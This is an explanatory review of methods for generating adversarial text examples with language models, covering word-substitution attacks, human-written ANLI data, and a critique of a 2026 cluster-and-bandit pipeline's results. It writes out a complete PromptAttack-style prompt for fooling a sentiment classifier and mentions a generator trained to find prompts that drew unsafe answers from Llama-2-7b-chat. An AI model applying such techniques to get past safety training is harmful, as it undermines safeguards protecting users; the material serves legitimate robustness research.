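# Using large language models to generate adversarial training examples for NLP models, and how the generated data fails

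## Adversarial examples and adversarial training for text

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model answers wrongly, while the correct answer stays clear to a person. The idea comes from image recognition. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) showed that a barely perceptible change to a picture can make a neural network misclassify it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reduced a network's error rate on a standard set of handwritten digits through adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) adopted both ideas, and since 2023 some have used large language models to write the altered texts.

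In an invented product review, a customer writes, "The battery lasts all day, but the screen scratches easily." The task is to name the reviewer's sentiment towards the screen, and the correct label is negative. This labelled text is the seed example, and any change to it is a perturbation, whether a typo, a swapped word, a paraphrase or an added sentence. A good perturbation is "You get a full day out of the battery, though it takes very little to scratch the screen." It keeps both facts, a customer might well have written it, and the label is still negative. If the target model, the one whose robustness is at stake, labels the new sentence positive, the sentence is an adversarial example for that model. Otherwise it is only a paraphrase, though it may still fool another model.

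Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, put the usual definition in symbols. For a classifier $f$ and a text $s$ that $f$ classifies correctly, an adversarial example is a text $s'$ with

$$\mathrm{sim}(s, s') \ge t \quad\text{and}\quad f(s') \ne f(s),$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is some measure of similarity and $t$ a threshold. The true label of $s'$ appears nowhere in this. No program can look it up, so closeness to $s$ has to stand in for it, and a loose measure of closeness lets in texts whose right answer has changed.

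### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test items that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the same share on harder data. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) defines it as expected accuracy on pairs $(x', y')$ from a distribution other than the training distribution. For adversarial tests, that distribution consists of perturbed texts. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed, and attackers attempt only the items that the model gets right before the attack.

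For example, in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) attacked their own Yelp review classifier, built on BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018. The attack cut its accuracy from 97.0% to 6.6%, a drop of 90.4 points. Dividing that drop by the original 97.0 gives a success rate of 93.2%. Both the accuracy after the attack and the success rate depend on the attack as well as the model. A weaker attack would give the same model a higher robust accuracy, and an attacker can raise the success rate just by lowering the similarity threshold.

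### The objective of adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem. For a training set of $n$ examples it comes to this:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{x' \in A(x_i)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $A(x_i)$ is the set of altered versions of $x_i$ that the attacker may use. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer moves away from $y_i$. The inner step is the attack, which finds the allowed version of each input with the highest loss. The outer step is the training, which adjusts the parameters to make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible. Ordinary training leaves out the inner step. If the loss is small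 for every allowed version of an input, no allowed attack on that input can succeed, but attacks outside the set still might.

For images, the allowed set is typically every picture in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount, and the attacker finds one with a high loss by following the gradient of the loss. For text, the set has to consist of rewordings, and a rewording can change the correct label while $y_i$ stays fixed. Suppose the set includes "the screen scratches rarely". A good model will correctly classify this as positive and incur a large loss against the old label, "negative". The inner maximisation selects for large losses, so it will tend to pick this sentence, and the outer step will then train the model to misclassify it.

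Text researchers usually replace the exact inner search with a finite set of altered examples, which they mix into the training data. Liu and Sun (2023), in *End-to-end Adversarial Sample Generation for Data Augmentation*, minimise a weighted sum of losses, $\sum_i \lambda_i L(s_i)$, with $\lambda_i = 1$ for original examples and less than 1 for generated ones, which they expect to be noisier. Another method adds small disturbances inside the network during training, often to the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) classes this as regularisation. The method is mathematically close to adversarial training for images, but the disturbed numbers don't correspond to an actual sentence, so a person can't read them and judge the label.

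Plain data augmentation also adds altered copies of the training examples, for instance by translating them into another language and back, but without regard to where the target model fails. Liu and Sun argue that models trained this way remain open to attack, since attacks target a particular model's weak points. Adding the reworded battery review to the training set is adversarial training if it was added because the target model got it wrong, and augmentation if it was added regardless. The distinction is less clear in practice. Liu and Sun's generator learns to fool one stand-in classifier, and they then reuse its output to train other models, which avoids the long search against each new target.

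### What changes when the input is text

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard example from images, in which a network recognises a panda but fails on a second picture that looks identical to a human. Text has no counterpart because words are discrete, so anyone who compares the original and altered text can see every perturbation. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed that a text perturbation should satisfy linguistic constraints, depending on the use: it should keep the meaning, stay grammatical, stay close to the original in spelling, and arouse no suspicion in a reader.

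A one-word edit can also change the correct label. Replacing "easily" with "rarely" in the battery review makes the label positive, although the two sentences are nearly the same by most automatic measures. Researchers make such edits on purpose to create counterfactual examples, on which a robust model should change its answer.

An adversarial training example has to keep the original text's label, but its meaning can change. For example, adding "the battery lasts two days" to a review that says "the screen scratches easily" gives new information about the phone without changing the sentiment towards the screen. Less often, an edit keeps the meaning but changes the label. Morris and colleagues imagine a task of classifying passages as Modern or Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" would have this effect.

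### Word-substitution attacks

Before large language models, the most popular way to make adversarial text was to swap words for synonyms. Misspellings also fooled models, but a spell-checker can correct many of them. Jin and colleagues' TextFooler is a typical synonym-swapping attack. It needs only the target model's predictions and confidence scores, not access to its internals.

The program ranks the words by importance, deleting each one to measure how far the model's score for the correct label falls. In the battery review, "scratches" would presumably rank near the top. The program skips function words such as "the" and "none". Starting with the most important word, it collects up to 50 of that word's neighbours in a word-embedding space built to place synonyms close together. It discards candidates with a different part of speech and those that make the sentence too different from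 the original, according to a sentence-similarity model. If any remaining candidates flip the target model's answer, the program keeps the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it uses the candidate that most lowers the score for the correct label and moves on to the next word.

This worked very well against the models of 2019. BERT's accuracy on SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs, fell from 89.4% to 4.0% with 18.5% of the words changed. But a word's neighbours in embedding space are often not synonyms in context. For "scratches", the list might include "scrapes", which preserves the complaint, and "itches", which makes it nonsensical. Jin and colleagues reported errors of this kind, including a sentence in which "testify" replaced "shows", so that a man "testify the ransom money".

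Morris and colleagues asked people to rate how well TextFooler's changes preserved meaning on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.28, below their proposed minimum of 4. For half of the perturbations, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original. When they tightened the similarity thresholds until human judges agreed that the meaning survived, and added the grammar checker as a filter, attack success on BERT fell from between 85% and 95%, depending on the dataset, to between 5% and 15%. Most of TextFooler's successful attacks therefore depended on changes that readers would not accept.

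Hauser and colleagues gave an even harsher estimate, that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks by four methods do not preserve meaning. They had people rate single substitutions and then multiplied the probabilities, so an attack counts as valid only if every swap in it is acceptable. Since 24% of TextFooler's swaps passed, an attack that changes three words has little more than a 1% chance of being valid. The calculation wrongly treats the swaps as independent, and requiring every swap to be acceptable is a strict standard.

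Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured something closer to what a trainer needs, which is whether readers still give an altered text its original label. They asked 378 people to label the sentiment of texts from nine word-based attacks. The answers matched the original label for 71.9% of the altered texts, against 88.8% for unaltered ones. TextFooler's texts scored 85.9%, not significantly worse than the originals, while those from BAE and CLARE, two attacks that use a language model to fill in a blank, scored 55.4%, slightly better than guessing between two labels. TextFooler can do badly in Hauser and colleagues' study and acceptably here because a review can lose much of its meaning and still sound negative. Readers marked 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered.

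Some of the problems are inherent in swapping one word at a time. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), even substitutions chosen by people added grammatical errors to 34.7% of the texts.

Researchers disagreed about whether training on such examples helps. In a preliminary test, Jin and colleagues added TextFooler's output to BERT's training data, and accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on movie reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. Morris and colleagues repeated the movie-review experiment with 7,382 TextFooler examples, and again with the 825 that their stricter version could find. Averaging over five runs, they found no significant change in robustness in either case.

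### Adversarial examples written by people

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis (the hypothesis is definitely correct), contradicts it (definitely incorrect) or leaves it open (neutral). Careless rewording can change the correct label. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the premise that a kid with a red hat is running entails the hypothesis that a kid is running, but replacing "kid" with "girl" in the hypothesis changes the correct label to neutral.

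*Adversarial NLI* (ANLI) is the best-known attempt to have people write examples that fool a model. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) showed paid writers a passage and a target label, and asked them to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that a model would misclassify. Writers saw the model's prediction after each attempt and had up to five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. When a hypothesis fooled the model, other people checked the label. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the results and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. In one example, the passage contrasts melee weapons with ranged ones, and the hypothesis claims that melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat. The model incorrectly labeled it as entailment.

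The models disagreed with the writer's label on 18.5% of examples, but checkers confirmed the label for only about half of those, 9.5% of the total. People who are paid when they fool a model also produce many wrong labels.

The verified data made models more robust. RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, scored 31.1% on the ANLI test sets after training on ordinary NLI data, slightly below the 33% expected from random guessing. It scored 53.7% after ANLI's training examples and one other dataset were added, and its accuracy on SNLI did not change. It scored 49.7% on test items by writers who had not contributed to the training set, so some of the gain may come from learning particular writers' habits.

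ANLI is still used because models can score well on ordinary NLI benchmarks by relying on shortcuts. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from the test items. Systems that answer directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, a standard crowdsourced dataset, mostly because of cues such as negation words in the hypothesis. On ANLI they kept 14–29%. On a subset of the intact ANLI items, Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, scored 77.9%, Qwen3.8-27B 75.2%, GPT-4o 71.4% and a fine-tuned RoBERTa 56.1%. ANLI is also used to test models trained on machine-written adversarial hypotheses, as in *VAULT* (2025).

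### Prompts and demonstrations

Writing adversarial examples by hand is slow. ANLI's writers took almost five minutes on average for each verified example, not counting the checkers' time. Word substitution is automatic but produces clumsy text. A large language model is also automatic and writes much better prose. Its output depends on the prompt, the text a user gives it as input.

*Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes LLM-Attack, which uses a zero-shot prompt, one that contains only instructions. Like earlier attacks, LLM-Attack ranks words by importance and then replaces them. It finds replacements by asking the language model ChatGLM-Pro for synonyms of a given word in a given sentence, with the instruction that the new sentence keep its meaning and grammar. Two evaluators' labels matched the original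 for 89.1% of LLM-Attack's examples, compared with 78.3% for TextFooler and 77.2% for BAE under the same constraints, and 90.2% for unmodified text. The evaluators suspected tampering in 13.0% of LLM-Attack's examples, compared with 56.5% of TextFooler's. However, LLM-Attack fooled the target model less often. On movie reviews, its success rate was 25.5%, compared with 31.4% for TextFooler under the same constraints and 89.8% without them.

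A prompt may also contain demonstrations, which are worked examples of the task placed before the real input. For the third round of ANLI, *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026) builds each demonstration from a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label, then adds the test item in the same layout without the label, for the model to fill in. To get a model to write perturbations, the demonstration has to show one, for example a seed such as the battery review, followed by a reworded version that is still labeled negative.

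## How a prompted model produces training data, step by step

One prompt gives one rewritten review. To get a training set, researchers put the generator inside a loop. The details vary, but most versions go through these steps:

1. Choose seeds, usually from the target model's own training data.
2. Build a prompt from the seed, an instruction and the label that the new text should have, often with a few demonstrations.
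3. Sample one or more candidates from the generator.
4. Run the target model on each candidate and keep those where its answer differs from the intended label, which is the label that the procedure attaches to the text.
5. Check the intended labels, by hand or with judge models, which are language models that label each text afresh.
6. Mix what is left with original training data.
7. Retrain the target model on the mixture.
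8. Go round again with the retrained model, which makes different mistakes.

Step 4 usually comes before step 5 because it takes less compute. The target model is often a small classifier, while the judges are large. But if the generator writes a text that doesn't fit its intended label, a good target model will predict a different label, so step 4 keeps the mislabeled text and discards many correctly labeled ones.

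### How a generated text gets its label

The simplest rule is to give the generated text the seed's label, as with the reworded battery review. This works only if the rewording preserves whatever the label depends on, so methods that use the rule usually measure similarity to the seed. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) use one language model to rewrite a spam message and another to score how similar the result is to the original. If the score is too low, the first model produces another rewrite.

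A second option is to edit the seed and flip its label, as researchers do to make counterfactual examples. The new label is wrong if the edit doesn't change the correct answer.

A method can instead pick a label and have the generator write a new text to fit it. This suits NLI, where a premise can have any number of hypotheses, and ANLI's human writers worked this way. The label's accuracy then depends on how well the generator follows the instruction.

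In practice these rules blend. In *Mini-DA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a bank customer's question and its intent (what the customer wants), and asked for five new questions with the same intent and a similar meaning. *ADORE* (2025) describes an online shop's system for judging whether a product matches a search. Its generator changes attributes of the search or the product to produce pairs that should count as relevant or irrelevant, regardless of whether the original pair was relevant.

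### With and without the target model

Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) generated GNLI, an NLI corpus, without querying any target model (*A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*). They prompted a language model to list kinds of text, such as legal documents and student forums, and chose 38 of them. The model then wrote premises of each kind. A second model, tuned on the MNLI training set, generated a hypothesis and a label together for each premise, for a total of 684,929 examples.

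To check the labels, three of the researchers annotated 500 examples. At least two of them agreed on 490, and the generated label matched theirs in 80.41% of these. It matched in 89.53% of the 344 examples where all three agreed. Some of the mismatches are borderline cases, but about a tenth of the labels are wrong even when all three agreed. In most of their tests, a model needed around 300,000 of the generated examples to reach a decent accuracy.

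The alternative is to aim the data at a particular model's mistakes, and that model can be used at several steps of the process. Yang and colleagues use it to choose seeds. They split the training data into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, rotate, and generate new texts only for the questions the model got wrong. On a set of 2,047 banking questions, augmenting every question raised accuracy from 80.52% to 86.41%, while using only 573 of them as seeds raised it to 86.78%. They used the test set to decide when to stop, and accuracy varied between 85.3% and 86.8% from round to round, so the targeted data was about as good as the full set, with roughly a quarter of the seeds. On a Chinese dataset, 13% of the seeds gave 92.02% accuracy, compared with 92.13% for all of them.

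In *Learning from Generalization Patterns*, Song, Razdan and colleagues (2025) use patterns in a small model's errors to generate training data. They take 50 validation questions that the small model got wrong, have a larger model describe the likely cause of each error, and cluster the descriptions. For each cluster, the larger model writes a strategy for generating new examples and applies it to seeds from the training set, so no validation question enters the training data. Another model scores the results from 1 to 10, and batches scoring below 7 are rewritten. With 1,000 training examples, the average relative gain over ordinary fine-tuning was 32%. Nearly all of that gain comes from one benchmark, HellaSwag, where accuracy rose from 24.2% (chance level with four options) to 51.2%. On the other three benchmarks, accuracy rose by 2.0 to 3.2 percentage points. In a separate test on HellaSwag,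 removing the quality check lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, and removing the error patterns lowered it by 3.8.

Sultana and colleagues test each attempt on the target model during generation. If the target still answers correctly, a language model generates a possible explanation, and the next rewrite uses it. This repeats for up to eight rounds.

The generator itself can also be trained on the target's failures. *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (Li, Gao et al., 2024) sorts a generator's questions into those that the target model handles and those that it fails. It then trains the generator with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred outputs more probable relative to rejected ones, using the questions the target failed as the preferred outputs. After a few rounds the generator writes questions that are hard for this particular model. It found over 18 times as many prompts that drew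 unsafe answers from Llama-2-7b-chat as earlier methods had. *ADORE* similarly fine-tunes its generator repeatedly on outputs that the shop's live model got wrong.

Training the generator takes more work at the start but wastes fewer candidates. The alternative is to leave the generator unchanged, sample many candidates, and discard the ones the target model gets right.

### A worked case

*Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the approach that needs fewer resources and adds a learned rule for choosing among the target model's failures. The target is RoBERTa-base fine-tuned on SNLI, and the seeds are SNLI premises.

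For each premise, a program retrieves SNLI examples with similar premises to serve as demonstrations. It takes the same number for each of the three labels, two in the main setting, so the prompt isn't dominated by one kind of answer. It measures similarity by

$$s(p,x) = \alpha\, s_{\text{sem}}(p,x) + (1-\alpha)\, s_{\text{lex}}(p,x),$$

where $s_{\text{sem}}$ compares the meanings of premises $p$ and $x$ through their embeddings, and $s_{\text{lex}}$ is BM25, a keyword-matching score that gives rare words more weight. Kazoom and colleagues put both on a common scale and set $\alpha$ to 0.83. They also tried each score alone.

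Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 model from Meta, is then given the demonstrations, the premise and a label (entailment, contradiction or neutral), and asked for one short sentence that fits the label. The prompt template doesn't mention fooling a classifier. After demonstrations about a girl eating a burrito, the model's contradiction was "The girl threw the sandwich away." The generated sentences are ordinary NLI hypotheses, and some are adversarial only because the target model gets them wrong.

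Three judge models, Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, label each hypothesis that the target model labelled differently than intended. The hypothesis is kept only if all three give the intended label. One of the printed samples shows why the judges are needed. Llama was given demonstrations that describe a woman looking towards a valley and asked for a neutral hypothesis. It wrote "The woman is looking at something," which is entailed. A target model that labels it as entailment is correct, but the filter counts that answer as a failure, so only the judges can keep the example out of the training set.

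Of about 30,000 candidates per retrieval strategy, 6,637 survived with embedding-based retrieval and 5,991 with BM25. Most of the loss seems to come from the judges. In a separate test of panel size, 16,147 examples remained with Gemma as the only judge, 9,312 after adding Qwen, and 6,438 after adding Phi-4. Qwen therefore rejected 42% of the examples Gemma had accepted, and Phi-4 rejected 31% of those that remained. Some of these rejections are probably due to wrong labels, and others to judges being unreliable on this kind of text.

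#### Choosing which failures to train on

Kazoom and colleagues then add a new step, in which they embed the surviving examples and cluster them. No person labels the clusters, but they hope each one will correspond to a type of mistake, such as ignoring negation or confusing two names.

A contextual bandit then chooses among the clusters. It repeatedly receives a description of its options, picks some, and learns from the reward for those it picked. The description of cluster $k$ is a list of numbers $z_k$ that includes its size, the target's average loss and uncertainty on it, its mix of labels, its novelty and its past rewards. The list also includes the average agreement among the judges, which is the same for every cluster if every example was admitted by unanimous vote. A small neural network $f$ turns the list into a probability of selecting the cluster, $\pi(a_k = 1 \mid z_k) = \sigma(f(z_k))$,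 where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1.

The selected clusters share a fixed budget of examples in proportion to their size. After retraining on those examples and some original data, the program computes the reward

$$G = \Delta_{\text{rob}} - \beta_f\, \Delta_{\text{forget}} - \beta_c\, \Delta_{\text{cost}}.$$

$\Delta_{\text{rob}}$ is the gain in accuracy on a robustness validation set, $\Delta_{\text{forget}}$ is any loss of accuracy on clean validation data (zero if there is none), and $\Delta_{\text{cost}}$ is the share of the budget spent. The coefficients $\beta_f$ and $\beta_c$ weight the penalties for forgetting and cost. Suppose robust accuracy rises from 70% to 73%, clean accuracy falls from 90% to 89%, the whole budget is spent, $\beta_f = 1$ and $\beta_c = 0.01$. Then $G = 0.03 - 0.01 - 0.01 = 0.01$.

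If $G$ beats a running average of earlier rewards, an update makes the choices just taken more probable, and otherwise it makes them less probable. The update minimises

$$-(G-b)\sum_k \log \pi(a_k \mid z_k),$$

where $b$ is the running average, plus a term that encourages exploration.

From the formulas alone, I see two weaknesses that limit how much the program can learn. First, every selected cluster gets the same $G$, so a useful cluster gets the same score as a useless one chosen with it, and each compute-heavy retraining yields only one reward. Second, the selected clusters divide up the whole budget, so $\Delta_{\text{cost}}$ is close to 1 whatever the program picks, unless they hold too few examples to fill it.

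### What the retrained models scored

The table gives accuracy in per cent for RoBERTa-base on three test sets. The last two rows use the hybrid similarity score.

| Training | SNLI | ANLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 88.48 | 75.04 | 54.67 |
| With paraphrases | 84.73 | 72.39 | 50.01 |
| With GNLI | 89.42 | 77.07 | 57.61 |
| With the target's failures, no judges | 91.68 | 78.91 | 70.02 |
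| With the target's failures, three judges | 92.60 | 80.95 | 71.99 |

On these figures, a few thousand targeted examples did much better than GNLI's 685,000 untargeted ones, and paraphrases hurt performance. Several other results make the comparison less certain.

The main accuracy results can't be attributed to the bandit, because *VAULT*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports exactly the same three accuracies from a loop with no clusters and no bandit. That is hard to reconcile with the 2026 ablations, which remove one component at a time. In those, choosing clusters at random cuts SNLI accuracy to 89.70%, and dropping the clusters cuts it to 90.85%.

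There is better evidence for consulting the target model. Without the step that keeps only the examples that model gets wrong, accuracy was well below the full method's on all three datasets, at 89.15% on SNLI, 76.90% on ANLI and 66.50% on MultiNLI.

The judges improve accuracy less than their rejection rate suggests. With embedding-based retrieval, they raised it from 91.55% to 92.13% on SNLI and from 71.08% to 71.15% on MultiNLI. With BM25, they added 0.24 points on ANLI and 0.20 on MultiNLI. The largest gain in these comparisons was about two points, for the hybrid score on ANLI. A single judge gave 91.02% on SNLI, lower than any hybrid or embedding-based result without a judge at the same mixing ratio. Three much smaller judges (SmolLM2-360M, Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B) gave 90.96%. The filtered sets are smaller, so the judges may still save training time.

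The most striking gain, 17.32 points, was on MultiNLI (the MNLI of the previous section), but the starting model had been trained only on SNLI, whose premises are image captions. MultiNLI covers several genres, so almost any new kind of text might have helped. Kazoom and colleagues ran the same method on four other models, from SmolLM2-360M to RoBERTa-large. Those models started between 61.94% and 68.09% on MultiNLI, and their gains of 4.66 to 4.79 points are a better estimate of what the method adds.

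The GNLI baseline looks too weak. Hosseini and colleagues trained T5-small, a model about half the size of RoBERTa-base, on GNLI alone and reached 82.18% on MultiNLI, while Kazoom and colleagues' RoBERTa reached 57.61%. The paraphrase baseline's results are inconsistent. It lowers accuracy on all three test sets in the main comparison, but in the comparison across five models it raises RoBERTa-base's accuracy to 90.72% on SNLI, 78.12% on ANLI and 68.42% on MultiNLI.

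The ANLI figures are the strangest. Kazoom and colleagues report a starting accuracy of 75.04% for a small model trained only on SNLI. That is more than double RoBERTa's accuracy in Nie and colleagues' tests when it wasn't trained on ANLI. It is also higher than the 73.37% that Hosseini and colleagues' largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, reached after training on ANLI itself. Kazoom and colleagues may have used a different subset or scored it differently, but their ANLI numbers shouldn't be compared with anyone else's.

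They also tested the method on FEVER, a benchmark for checking claims against evidence. RoBERTa-large reached 82.45% label accuracy, compared with 80.24% for the best earlier system they list. The systems differ in many ways besides their training data, so the gap is weak evidence of how much the generated examples contributed.

### Mixing and forgetting

A model trained only on adversarial examples may lose accuracy on ordinary ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to mix in original data, and Kazoom and colleagues tested five ratios. With the hybrid score and all three judges, SNLI accuracy rose from 90.54% with no original data to 90.78%, 92.33%, 92.41% and 92.60% at ratios of 1:1, 1:2, 1:3 and 1:4.

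Even the model with no original data scored higher on SNLI than the starting model's 88.48%, so there was no forgetting to prevent. That may be because the generated examples reuse SNLI's premises and imitate its hypotheses.

The direction of the ratio is also unclear. In *VAULT*, Kazoom and colleagues define 1:4 as one original example for every four adversarial ones, but in a later test they describe the same setting as a generated-to-original ratio of 1:4, which means one adversarial example for every four originals. The second reading fits the results better, since accuracy then rises steadily as the share of original data grows from zero to 80%. Under the first, accuracy would be highest at 20% original data and lower at both zero and 50%. The first would also require over two million adversarial examples to go with all of SNLI's roughly 550,000 training pairs, unless most of the originals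 were left out.

An 80% share of clean data also came out best in a test by Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*. Their adversarial data didn't come from a language model. It was AddSent, a set of passages from the question-answering dataset SQuAD with a distracting sentence added to each. They fine-tuned ELECTRA-small, a model with 14 million parameters, on several mixtures:

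| Clean : adversarial | Accuracy on AddSent | Accuracy on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 53.99 | 78.16 |
| 90 : 10 | 64.78 | 63.54 |
| 80 : 20 | 66.57 | 62.85 |
| 70 : 30 | 50.90 | 50.19 |
| 50 : 50 | 45.62 | 44.87 |

Forgetting is severe here. With the best mixture, the model gained 12.58 points on adversarial questions but lost 15.31 on ordinary ones, and with more than 20% adversarial data it got worse at both. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh attribute this to the model's size. With the 80:20 mixture, ELECTRA-base, which has 110 million parameters, went from 68.90% to 88.43% on AddSent and from 85.46% to 89.97% on SQuAD. The SQuAD gain is in doubt because they list 10,570 clean training examples for the larger model, exactly the size of the SQuAD development set they use to measure clean accuracy. If these are the same questions, the model was tested on its training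 data.

*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports a similar threshold. Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, stayed stable with up to 20% synthetic data and got markedly worse beyond 30%. At 50%, performance fell by 15% to 41%, depending on the task. But Song and colleagues' model improved when they added synthetic data equal to half of their original training set, which made it a third of the mixture. The safe share probably depends on the size of the model, the quality of the generated text and how closely it resembles the original data, so a ratio from one study is a starting point for tuning in another.

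### How much the demonstrations matter

Kazoom and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations in the prompt. These are the accuracies with the hybrid score and three judges:

| Demonstrations | SNLI | ANLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 88.48 | 75.04 | 54.67 |
| 0 | 88.18 | 76.27 | 67.87 |
| 3 | 90.71 | 77.81 | 71.00 |
| 6 | 92.60 | 78.95 | 71.12 |
| 9 | 92.51 | 80.95 | 71.99 |

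With no demonstrations, the generated data left SNLI accuracy slightly below the starting model's, and without the judges it was even lower, at 87.51%. With three demonstrations, accuracy was more than two points above the starting model's. Going from six to nine made almost no difference on SNLI but added two points on ANLI. The headline figures for ANLI and MultiNLI match the results with nine demonstrations, although Kazoom and colleagues describe six as their main setting.

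On MultiNLI, by contrast, data written without any demonstrations already raised accuracy by 13.2 points, about three-quarters of the full gain. This fits the idea that a model trained only on image captions benefits from almost any other text. On SNLI, which the model had already learned, the generated examples helped only when the prompt showed the generator what SNLI looks like.

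## Prompting choices that matter

A researcher writing a prompt for a generator decides how many demonstrations to include, and can also name the kind of edit, limit its size, state the correct label and fix the output format. The program around the prompt sets the sampling temperature and may pass the target model's answers back to the generator. Some researchers have tested these choices by counting how often the generated texts fool a model, and others by training a classifier on the texts and measuring its accuracy. A mislabelled text can count as a success in the first test but lower the classifier's accuracy in the second, so the best prompt in one test isn't always the best in the other.

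### A complete prompt

PromptAttack, which first appeared in 2023, shows most clearly what such a prompt contains. Xu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, designed it to test a language model on examples that the model itself writes, so the generator and the target are the same. The prompt has three parts:

- The original input is the seed example with its correct label.
- The attack objective is a request for a new sentence that has the same meaning but that the model will classify differently.
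- The attack guidance names one type of perturbation and tells the generator to output only the new sentence. In a second version of the prompt, the guidance also includes demonstrations, five by default.

This is how a prompt with the same layout could look for the battery review:

> The review "The battery lasts all day, but the screen scratches easily." is negative about the screen. Rewrite it so that a careful reader would still call it negative about the screen, but a sentiment classifier would wrongly answer "positive". Change it only by paraphrasing. Keep every fact, add none, and use at most 25 words. These pairs show the kind of change: "The keys feel good, but two of them stick." becomes "Apart from two that stick, the keys feel good."; "The sound is great, though the strap broke in a week." becomes "It took the strap a week to break, but the sound is great."; "Setup was slow, but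 the picture is superb." becomes "The picture is superb once you get through the slow setup."; "The case is ugly, yet it fits perfectly." becomes "It fits perfectly, for such an ugly case."; "The camera is sharp, but it drains the battery." becomes "You get sharp photos from the camera and a drained battery." Print only the new version.

Line 1 is the original input. It mentions the screen because the review praises one thing and criticises another, so "negative" alone would not specify which opinion the generator should preserve.

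Lines 2 and 3 state the objective. In PromptAttack's version, the meaning must stay unchanged and the new sentence "should be classified as positive". A generator can meet the second condition by writing a sentence that really is positive. Line 2 specifies what a human reader should conclude, and line 3 makes clear that "positive" has to be the classifier's mistake.

Line 4 names a single kind of edit, so the researcher can compare kinds and combine their results later. Line 5 limits the edit. PromptAttack's instructions for smaller edits include limits such as "at most two words", but its paraphrase instructions have none.

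The demonstrations in line 6 all show the edit that line 4 names. They include favourable and unfavourable opinions so the generator doesn't learn to write only one kind. PromptAttack puts an arrow between the two halves of each pair, but the word "becomes" is safer because one small generator copied the arrow into its answers.

Line 7 matters because a program will send the whole output to the target model. If the generator starts with "Here is the new review", those words become part of the test item.

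A good answer to this prompt would be the paraphrase from the first section, "You get a full day out of the battery, though it takes very little to scratch the screen."

### The check after the prompt

PromptAttack doesn't rely on the generator to preserve the meaning. A program makes two measurements, which Xu and colleagues call a fidelity filter. The first is the share of words that changed, which may not exceed 15% for edits to characters and words. Edits to whole sentences have no such cap. The second is BERTScore, a similarity measure that matches each word of one sentence with the closest word of the other:

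$$h = \frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

Here $p$ is the average similarity between each word of the original and its best match in the new sentence, and $q$ is the same average in the other direction. Both use word embeddings from RoBERTa-large. The threshold for $h$ is between 0.92 and 0.94, depending on the dataset. If a new sentence fails the check, the program restores the original and counts the attempt as a failure.

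Several of the instructions allow changes to two words, which exceeds the cap in any sentence of 13 words or fewer. A generator that changed two words of the ten-word battery review would change 20% of it, so it would follow its instructions exactly and still fail the check.

### The kind of edit

Xu and colleagues tested nine kinds of edit against GPT-3.5 on six test sets from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The sets cover sentiment, duplicate questions and several forms of NLI. The table gives the average attack success rate, in per cent, after the fidelity check.

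| Edit | No demonstrations | Five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Put typos in up to two words | 10.09 | 10.05 |
| Change up to two letters | 14.60 | 16.58 |
| Add up to two characters at the end | 8.85 | 10.37 |
| Replace up to two words with synonyms | 3.23 | 6.76 |
| Delete up to two unimportant words | 5.31 | 8.41 |
| Add up to two neutral words | 9.67 | 13.36 |
| Add a meaningless user handle at the end | 13.70 | 15.23 |
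| Paraphrase | 9.57 | 14.96 |
| Change the syntax | 11.75 | 16.99 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that sentence-level edits are the strongest. Without demonstrations, however, the three sentence-level edits average only slightly more than the three character-level edits (11.7% against 11.2%), and they had the advantage of being allowed to change any number of words. The clearest result is that synonym replacement, the standard method before large language models, was the weakest of the nine edits.

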